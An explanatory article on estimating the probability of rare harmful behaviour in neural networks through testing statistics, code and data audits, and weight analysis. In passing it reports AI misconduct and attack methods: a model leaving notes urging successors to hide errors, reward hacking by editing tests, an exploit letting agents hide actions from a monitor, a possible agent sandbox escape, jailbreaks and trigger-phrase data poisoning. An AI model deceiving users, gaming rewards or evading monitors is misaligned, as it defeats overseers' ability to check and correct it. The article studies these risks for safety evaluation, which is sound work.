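# Estimating the probability that a neural network will behave in a given way by auditing its code and analysing its weights

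## What does it mean to give the probability that a neural network will do something?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and only a little on instructions that programmers wrote. Developers usually learn how a network behaves by running it on test inputs. This works badly for harmful behaviour that is very rare, because a test of ordinary size will probably contain no example of it. Researchers have therefore turned to other evidence, including the code, the numbers inside the network, and mathematical arguments about both. They want to use this evidence to estimate the probability that the network will do some specified thing. People use such a probability in at least three senses, and any cleverer method of estimating it has to be more efficient than plain testing.

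### Code, weights and input

A language model, for example, is a network that continues a text. Its code is short and generic. The program cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers and applies a simple non-linear function. After the last layer, the program has a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the layers compute are the activations, which change with every input. A harmless network and a dangerous one can run exactly the same code and differ only in their weights.

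Anyone who has a network's code and weights can compute its scores for any single input, but this does not summarise its behaviour over all the inputs it might receive. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies networks with one to four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. These networks are tiny by current standards, but there are still more than 10⁴⁶ possible inputs of just ten tokens, too many to check one by one. An analyst also cannot study the tokens separately and add up their effects, because in a non-linear program two changes together may do something that neither does alone.

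Someone can know every step of a program and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's post about work done there by Wu and Hilton, gives the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Every step of the function is public, but nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular string chosen in advance. The probability of that string is still easy to estimate. If the function's output looks like a series of coin tosses, the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. So it can be possible to estimate how likely a behaviour is without finding an example of it.

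Black-box methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), argues for white-box methods using the example of an imaginary network that works out the current year from clues in its input and behaves well until 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but other details might reveal that it is being tested. A white-box method could in principle find the branch that checks the year. Hilton acknowledges that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary. His own black-box search methods use gradients, which measure how much a score would change if the input changed slightly, and computing gradients requires the weights.

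### Three probabilities

Wu and Hilton write the quantity they want as

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x a random draw from D.

D is the input distribution, a stated population of inputs with their frequencies. M is the network. C is the behaviour detector, a rule, person or second program that returns 1 if an output counts as the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. In the experiments, D might be random strings of hexadecimal characters, and C might check whether a particular token gets the highest score. Once D, M and C are fixed, the probability p is a definite number, whether or not anyone can work it out.

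Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, and at higher values it chooses at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Hilton treats these random choices as extra random bits that come with the input, so the formula stays the same.

The probability can also be a frequency across training runs, meaning how often a training recipe produces a network that behaves in a certain way. The same code and data yield a different network for each random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, because the seed typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) drew attention to the fact that networks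 that do equally well on ordinary test data can differ in important respects because of the seed alone.

The behaviour of a trained language model can also depend on the random seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein further trained twelve openly available models on computer code with security flaws, which can bring out hostile answers to unrelated questions. They used two seeds per model and compared each result with the same model trained on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. One occurrence in two training runs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a frequency anywhere between about 1 and 99 per cent, and every further observation requires another training run. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model had a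 harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 after further training runs that differed only in the seed.

The seed also affects which inputs make a network misbehave. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that networks with the same data and safety training, but separate initial training runs, are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal). An estimate of p applies only to one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to estimate p again.

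In the third sense, a probability is an auditor's credence, or degree of belief. A particular network either contains a branch that stays inactive until 2032 or it doesn't, so an auditor who puts the chance at 5 per cent is not reporting a frequency. Another auditor with different evidence may reasonably give a different probability.

Confusing credence with frequency leads to mistakes. Suppose an auditor is 99 per cent sure that a network never produces a certain output, and expects that if she is wrong, it does so once in a hundred uses. Her probability of seeing the output on the next use is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The probability is the same for a second network that is known to produce the output at a rate of one in 10,000. Over a million uses, however, the second network will almost certainly produce it, about a hundred times, while the auditor gives the first a 99 per cent chance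 of never doing so.

### One network, several figures

Even the plain frequency p can change considerably for the same network when D, C or the temperature changes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a single-author preprint, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five seeds each. A larger Llama model served as the detector and sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. It classified 5.9 per cent of the answers as full compliance, or about 17 per cent when partial answers were included. With another company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the detector, the combined figure rises to about 21 per cent.

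The choice of requests matters even more. The compliance rate was 45.9 per cent on the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search labelled as asking for copyrighted material. The network would therefore look far worse if the test set had more of these requests, and better if it had none.

Raising the temperature can make a network's behaviour on individual prompts much less predictable while the average over prompts stays low. At temperature zero, 5.1 per cent of the prompts got a different verdict on at least one of the five seeds, compared with 23.6 per cent at temperature one. (The first figure should in theory be zero. Larsen attributes it to small differences in the arithmetic of graphics processors and to noise in the detector.) Yet average compliance across the four networks in the study was lowest at temperature one, at 3.0 per cent, perhaps because the answers had become less coherent.

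Two networks can have the same overall probability of failure, say 0.01, but behave differently when users repeat a prompt. Suppose one always fails on 1 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, while the other fails 1 per cent of the time on every prompt. If a user picks a prompt at random and repeats it a hundred times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 per cent with the first network and 63 per cent with the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures an "elicitation probability" for each query, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour, and studies how these probabilities vary across queries.

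*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that much published work on jailbreaks compares success rates that estimate different quantities, because what a rate estimates depends on the population of requests, the criterion of success, the conditions of the attack and how the tester combines repeated attempts. The paper also distinguishes the criterion a tester cares about from the detector used to stand in for it. For example, a detector for the word "hibiscus" could be perfectly precise at finding that word and still be useless as a measure of safety.

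When a behaviour is rare, the detector's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If a network misbehaves once in a million outputs and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, counting the flagged outputs will overestimate the rate of misbehaviour about a thousandfold. Someone then has to check the flagged outputs by hand, which helps with false alarms but doesn't find the cases the detector missed.

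### Running and counting

The obvious way to estimate p is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing n inputs from D, running the network on each and dividing the number of failures by n. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for small p the relative error is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the sample contains. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

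This is a lenient standard, because an interval of one standard error either side of the estimate contains the true value only about two times in three. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that estimating p to within 10 per cent of its value at 95 per cent confidence takes about 380 million runs when p = 10⁻⁶. A margin of 40 per cent takes 24 million, or 34 million with the more cautious exact method. They insist on margins relative to p because even a fixed margin of 0.0004 would, at p = 10⁻⁶, give an interval from zero to 0.0004, which is hundreds of times wider than p.

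To check their methods, Wu and Hilton ran each of their small networks on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur on average only about four times in that many runs, so the ground truth has a relative error of nearly 50 per cent at that end of the range. The methods being tested were limited to 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, in which simple counting would almost always give an estimate of zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also look for a better method than counting in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, noting that direct sampling is highly inefficient for rare failures.

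### What a clean test allows one to conclude

A test of a rare behaviour usually ends with no failures. The estimated probability of failure is then zero, which isn't credible, so an upper limit is more useful. If the true probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Ten thousand clean runs therefore give a limit of 0.0003, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean runs.

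*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) explains that this rule comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, the standard exact method for counts of successes and failures. The two-sided version, which splits the 5 per cent between a lower and an upper limit, gives about 3.7/n instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson limits to the probability of harmful output and notes that the lower limit often stays at zero unless the sample is enormous. Even when a failure is observed, the interval can be wide. One failure in 10,000 runs gives an interval from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, a factor of more than 200.

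A Bayesian analysis gives nearly the same upper limit. It starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about p before the test, and updates it on the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after n clean runs is Beta(1, n + 1). Its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or roughly 3/(n + 1).

| Clean runs | Exact 95% limit | 95% limit, uniform prior | Mean of p, uniform prior |
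|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.238 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0292 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.00029953 | 0.00029950 | 0.00010 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000010 | 0.00000033 |

The two limits agree numerically but mean different things. The exact limit comes from a procedure that, whatever p is, produces a value that is too low in at most 5 per cent of tests. The Bayesian limit is a credence about this particular p, and it depends on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that this dependence is strong when no failures have been observed. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 per cent, while a prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15 per cent gives 0.11 per cent. Even priors that supposedly express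 ignorance differ from one another. The uniform prior, as they note, puts half its weight on values of p above 0.5, which hardly anyone would believe about a drug reaction. That is also implausible for a catastrophic failure of a commercial chatbot.

The rule's limit of three failures in the next n runs applies to the average number of failures. Tuyl and colleagues show that the actual number varies around this average, so the rule does not forecast that the next n runs will contain at most three failures. Under the uniform prior, after 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is only about one half.

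This assumes independent draws from D. Ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty requests are not independent, so the true limit may be much higher than 3/n.

### Small probabilities and large numbers of uses

Jones and colleagues observe that testers use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per query will occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected number of occurrences is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability per query and n is the number of queries). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events as becoming "eventual certainties" under large-scale use.

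How much this matters depends on the harm. A thousand rude answers in a billion are a nuisance, but some behaviours must not happen even once. If a developer wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of such a behaviour in a billion uses, p must be below about 10⁻¹¹. Demonstrating that by test runs alone would take about 300 billion runs in which the behaviour never occurs.

### What would make an estimate usable

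A probability estimate must first specify the input distribution D precisely enough for someone else to draw inputs from it and repeat the count. "Typical use" is too vague. The estimate should also state the detector used to identify the behaviour and the sampling temperature. Users may send different inputs after release, a change known as distribution shift, so readers need to know which distribution the estimate was for.

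A reader also needs to know how large the estimate's error is likely to be, and in which direction. Jones and colleagues used a small test to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query in a large deployment. They report that their main method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, whereas an unbiased method would have been too low in half. These errors are large by engineering standards, but a reader can allow for them.

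Calibration is harder to establish. A method is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives a probability of one in a thousand, about one in a thousand happen. A single rare event cannot test this, so Wu and Hilton tested their methods on 256 different target tokens for each network and input distribution, all with counts from the long runs. They also used a scoring rule that remains sensitive to very small probabilities. No comparable set of known answers exists for catastrophic behaviour in a full-size network, so any trust in the method has to rest on its performance in easier cases.

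The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision. Suppose a developer will release a network only if it expects fewer than ten harmful events in a billion uses, a threshold of 10⁻⁸. An estimate of 10⁻¹¹ that is right to within a factor of 100 is precise enough, because the true probability is then at most about 10⁻⁹. An upper limit of 0.0003, from 10,000 runs with no harmful events, is 30,000 times the threshold, so even a rigorous limit of that size can't show whether the network meets it.

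A cautious limit is not always the safe choice, either. *The First Positive* (2000), by Smith, Winkler and Fryback, describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for the rate of false alarms, which puts the probability that she was ill at 1.7 per cent. Under the three researchers' actual belief about the test, which had a mean of one false alarm in 14,000, the probability was 5.3 per cent. The cautious limit therefore made the illness look about a third as likely as they believed it was. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution of their belief about p, and that the part of it to use should depend on the decision being made.

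## What can be learned from reading the code?

Testing cannot show that a failure is rarer than about one in a million without millions of runs, so an auditor might also examine the developers' code and training data. The architecture code defines the network's layers. The training code adjusts the weights and includes reward functions, which are programs that score the network's attempts at a task. The training data is the text and other material from which the network learns. The serving software runs the finished model for its users. Each can settle certain questions, a few of them almost completely, but an auditor cannot determine how the network will behave by reading any of them.

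### Architecture and training code

The architecture code determines the form of a network's output. For a language model, it also shows the vocabulary size, the maximum number of tokens the network can process at once and how much arithmetic it does to produce each new token. An auditor can therefore assign some events a probability of zero without running the network. For example, a network that outputs only scores for text tokens cannot directly return a photograph, though it might write a program that draws one. The code does not show which token will score highest on a given input, and nearly every behaviour that worries people depends on that.

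Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the network's attempts and the training code changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An auditor can learn what training rewarded by reading the reward function. Suppose the function gives full marks to any program that passes its tests, and the network has permission to edit the tests. Training can then reward cheating, and a careful auditor would notice this before anyone ran the network. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the network ever found the loophole, how often it did so, or whether the cheating spread to other tasks.

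Researchers have to look at trained networks to answer those questions. Apollo Research tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, and its catalogue *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 paper on "reward-seeking", the tendency to do whatever seems likely to please a grader. The paper found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases this tendency. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. It seems unlikely that anyone would have predicted those notes from the reward functions alone.

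### Training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for a known text, such as the answers to a test or a document that the developer promised to exclude. It is much harder to find text that the auditor doesn't know to look for. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught networks to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough both for networks with 600 million weights and for networks with 13 billion, although the larger ones trained on far more text.

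If a collection of 500 million documents contains 250 such documents, a randomly chosen document has a one in two million chance of being one of them. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing any. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 6 million to have a 95 per cent chance. A computer could search the whole collection, but only if someone knew what to search for.

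A person who reads every line of the training data may still be unable to see some of its influences on a network. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a network a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original network on those lists, it came to prefer owls too. The effect mostly vanished when the two networks came from different base models. A data audit alone therefore can't establish whether such lists are harmless, because that depends on the weights of the network trained on them.

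Outsiders often know very little about the training data. Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, lists OpenAI's five largest sources of new human-generated data as "Not disclosed" in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

### The software around the model

Reviewing the serving software is much closer to ordinary auditing. The software determines which tools the model can use, how long its answers may be, whether a filter checks them and whether a monitor records what the model does. If the software provides no way to send email, the model can't send any through it, whatever its weights.

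Such guarantees depend on the software having no defects, and outside reviewers have found some. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to internal code and documents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

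An auditor must also know that the audited version is the one in use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, in six hours of expert effort. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not check whether the final configuration worked. Reviewing a filter's code gives little assurance about an answer if the filter was off or had different settings when the model wrote it.

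Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For instance, a company may have an excellent monitor but not use it on some of its internal agents.

### One recipe, many networks

A harmless network and a dangerous one can share the same architecture code and serving software, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by reading these.

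The training code and data narrow down what the weights could be, because they describe the process that produced them. Together with the random seed and the exact behaviour of the hardware, they determine the weights in principle. But the only known way to find the weights is to run the training, and the auditor can then examine the network itself instead of guessing from the code and data.

The same training code and data can produce different weights with each random seed, so the frequency of the target behaviour may also differ between seeds. Someone who knows the code and data but not the weights can at best say how that frequency is distributed over seeds. For example, if one training run in ten produces a network that fails in 1 per cent of uses, and the other nine produce networks that never fail, the average failure probability is 0.1 per cent, but no network has that failure rate.

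In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers also tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A reviewer with only the code and data would have had to make the same prediction for all 100 networks.

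More recent work suggests that the spread across seeds depends heavily on what one measures. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 complete training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, with a few outliers. But *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which some seeds produce a network that succeeds and others one that fails, with few results in between. The hostile answers that Schreiber and Goldstein studied also depended on the seed, appearing in some models with only one of the two. A recipe may therefore be a good guide to average performance but a poor guide to a particular rare behaviour. For the largest models the spread is mostly unknown, because few developers would pay for a second full training run just to measure it.

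### From a review to a number

One way to estimate how many defects a code review has missed comes from biology. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two reviewers read the same program separately. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, so she presumably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain unfound. The general formula for the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the reviewers' counts and m is the number of defects they both found.

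When the numbers are small, this method, called capture–recapture, is very sensitive to the size of the overlap. An overlap of 5 would give an estimated total of 24, with 7 unfound, while an overlap of 7 would give about 17, with 2 unfound.

The method also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 5 obvious defects, which everyone finds, and 40 subtle ones, each of which a given reviewer has a one in eight chance of finding. Two reviewers will each find about 10 defects, with between 5 and 6 in common on average. The formula then gives a total of about 18, when there are actually 45. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested such methods on real inspections and concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than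 four inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low.

AI reviewers may make this worse, because two that run on the same model will probably miss many of the same things. Their lists would overlap heavily, and the formula would wrongly suggest that few defects remain. Reviewers with a lot of material may still rely on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers later had so many records to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

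Even an exact count of defects would not give a probability of failure. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) estimates how often individual defects in nine IBM products caused trouble for customers. The table gives the paper's distribution for one product. The last column is each group's share of the defects divided by its average time to failure, scaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

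| Average years of use before a defect causes a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 16 | 2.1% | 13% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 160 | 10.3% | 6% |
| 500 | 17.8% | 3% |
| 1,600 | 28.8% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 34.2% | 1% |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the defects cause about two-thirds of the failures, and the least harmful third cause hardly any. If the four unfound defects in the earlier example each caused a failure once in 5,000 years, users would see one failure in 1,250 years. If each caused one every 1.6 years, users would see one about every five months. The reviewers' lists don't show which case is true, because how easily a reader spots a defect may have little to do with how often users trigger it.

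The number of defects in a neural network is hard to define. Reviewers can list the defects in its serving software, but a harmful tendency in the weights may be spread over millions of numbers, none of which is wrong on its own.

### Why very high reliability is hard to demonstrate

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software for uses such as flight control, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. Even a thousand copies running side by side would take about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours of testing. Other engineers had proposed models that extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers remove defects, but Butler and Finelli argued that these models also need impractically long tests to establish such low failure rates.

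Another way to make a program more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of it and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can check each version's failure rate, but to check independence at that level they would have to observe joint failures, which would take far too long. Experiments have also found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. A developer who multiplies a model's rate of harmful answers by the rate at which a filter misses them is also assuming that the failures are independent.

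Testers of language models are in a somewhat better position because they can run many queries in parallel, but the strictest thresholds still require far more runs than an ordinary test includes.

Code review might reduce the number of tests needed by supplying a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this idea in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that someone who starts out nearly ignorant and then sees a period without failures should expect an even chance of another equally long period without failures, as with the uniform prior earlier. A practical amount of testing can leave someone very confident in a very low failure rate only if they were nearly that confident before testing.

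If an auditor's prior for p is a Beta distribution, as in the previous section, with parameters 1 and 10⁹, its mean is about one in a billion before any testing. A million clean runs lower that mean by only 0.1 per cent. Almost all her confidence comes from the prior, so her conclusion depends on what justified it. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence for such a prior, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof. They thought this evidence could reasonably raise confidence, but they found no sound way to turn it into a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The case seems weaker still for neural networks, because the same training recipe could produce many different networks, and a review that finds no fault in the recipe doesn't show which one the developer got.

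### Adding up a program's paths

For some programs, analysts can calculate a probability from the code. Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012) introduced a method for this in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*. A tool works through the program with symbols such as x and y in place of actual inputs. Whenever it reaches an "if", it follows both branches and records the condition for each. To get the probability of a path, it counts the inputs that meet all the conditions along that path and divides by the number of possible inputs. The probability of the target behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

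Suppose x and y are random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a program fails in two situations. If x is above 900, it fails when y equals x, which covers 100 of the million possible pairs. If x is 900 or less, it fails when x + y is at most 10, which covers 45 pairs. The failure probability is therefore exactly 145 in a million, which we can work out without running the program. If loops create too many paths to follow, an analysis tool stops at some depth and reports the probability of the unexplored paths separately. Adding this to the probability of the failures already found gives an upper limit on the failure probability.

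The method scales poorly to neural networks. Many networks use units that leave a positive number unchanged (on) or replace a negative one with zero (off). Each unit therefore acts like an "if" with two branches, and a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. The network is a linear function within each pattern, which is easy to analyse, but a network with 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

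The number of patterns that can actually occur may be much lower. A single layer of ten units with two inputs has 1,024 conceivable patterns, but each unit's switching point is a line in the plane, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. *Probabilistic Symbolic Analysis of Neural Networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of analysis to small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. With thousands of inputs, the geometry rules out far fewer patterns, and measuring the volume of even one region exactly becomes impractical. Many modern language models also use smooth functions in place of on–off units, so they have no separate patterns to count. To prove things about larger networks, researchers generally group many patterns together and accept looser limits.

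### OpenAI's outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI began giving outsiders access to much of the material discussed above. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage saying that they can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), depending on what each evaluation needs.

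The four have different access. Goodfire will analyse the networks' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to OpenAI's description in the newsletter thezvi, METR will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and study records of misbehaviour. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists models, transcripts, selected tests and safety documents among the things its staff may see, but it doesn't list source code.

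Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of the training recipe. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News reports that they will get relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning with the rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. They are looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

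- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests suggest that it has no propensity to do so;
- it never attempted subversion during internal use;
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Code and data are most relevant to the claim about incentives, although a reviewer who finds no bad incentive may have missed one. The claim about internal use concerns a finite set of past events, so complete records and a perfect monitor could settle it. They would also give an upper limit on the rate of attempts in future use, if sessions are independent and future use resembles past use. If the monitor catches only a fraction q of attempts and finds none in n sessions, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(qn). For a million sessions and a monitor that catches half the attempts, the limit is 6 in a million. The claim about detection is essentially a claim about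 q, and the exploit that METR and Redwood found is a reason not to assume that q is close to one.

Apollo Research does not appear to be planning a calculation of this kind. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' claims. According to the text thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims, each with methods, conclusions and limitations. The summaries of its earlier assessments give verdicts in words, often by comparison with older models. For example, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. A reader can't tell from such a verdict whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. The two reports will probably give verdicts of the same sort.

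The terms of access would make a numerical estimate difficult anyway. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. The material assessors see is therefore not a random sample, so the formulas for clean tests and overlapping reviews do not strictly apply. METR thinks evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code, Mother Jones reports. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects to limits on whom the assessors can talk to, because employees can tell them what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI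 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

By early December, Apollo itself was complaining about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Conclusions about that part might not hold for the rest of the model's training, and the differences between seeds are a reason for caution about applying them to the next model, even if OpenAI trains it with much the same code.

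## Can an output too rare to observe be given a probability?

Reading the code may make an auditor more or less confident in a network, but it doesn't produce a value for p, the probability of the target behaviour. Plain Monte Carlo sampling can estimate p, but it takes about 100/p runs. Other methods run the network only a modest number of times and learn more from each run than whether the behaviour occurred. Researchers can't check such a method against a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have tried these methods on harmless outputs whose probabilities they could establish by brute force.

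### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small networks, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. One distribution consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of unrelated English words and a third of Python tokens ending in a colon. A fourth starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation. In all eight, the tokens are independent, so the exact probability of any input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

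The target behaviour was always a particular token getting the highest score. There were 256 such tokens for each network and distribution, making 6,144 cases. Their true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from counts over 4.3 billion runs. The methods were limited to roughly 65,536 runs, and a one-in-a-million token has about a 6 per cent chance of appearing even once in a plain count of that many.

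Wu acknowledges in the Alignment Research Center's post that this setting is unrealistic. A developer who feared a single token could block it with a filter, and the behaviour that worries people usually involves long answers or a series of actions. The setting is useful because it shows how wrong each estimate is.

### Drawing inputs that favour the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution D′ in which the target behaviour is more common than in the original input distribution D. The analyst runs the network on these inputs and gives each input x that produces the behaviour a weight of D(x)/D′(x), its probability under D divided by its probability under D′. All other inputs get a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p, the probability of the behaviour under D.

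If the input is five random hexadecimal characters and a network produces the target only for "fffff", the true probability is 1/16⁵, about one in a million. Let D′ choose "f" half the time at each position and split the remaining probability equally among the other fifteen characters. On average, one draw in 32 is then "fffff", and each success has a weight of (1/16 ÷ 1/2)⁵ = 1/32,768. Multiplying 1/32 by 1/32,768 gives the true probability, 1/16⁵. A thousand draws give about 31 successes and a relative error of about 18 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 34 million runs for the same precision.

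The hard part is choosing D′. Suppose the network also produces the target for "00000", which doubles the true probability. Under D′ that input comes up once in 24 million draws, so a thousand draws will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will then be half the true value, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the rare sample that includes "00000" would give an estimate about 12,000 times too high.

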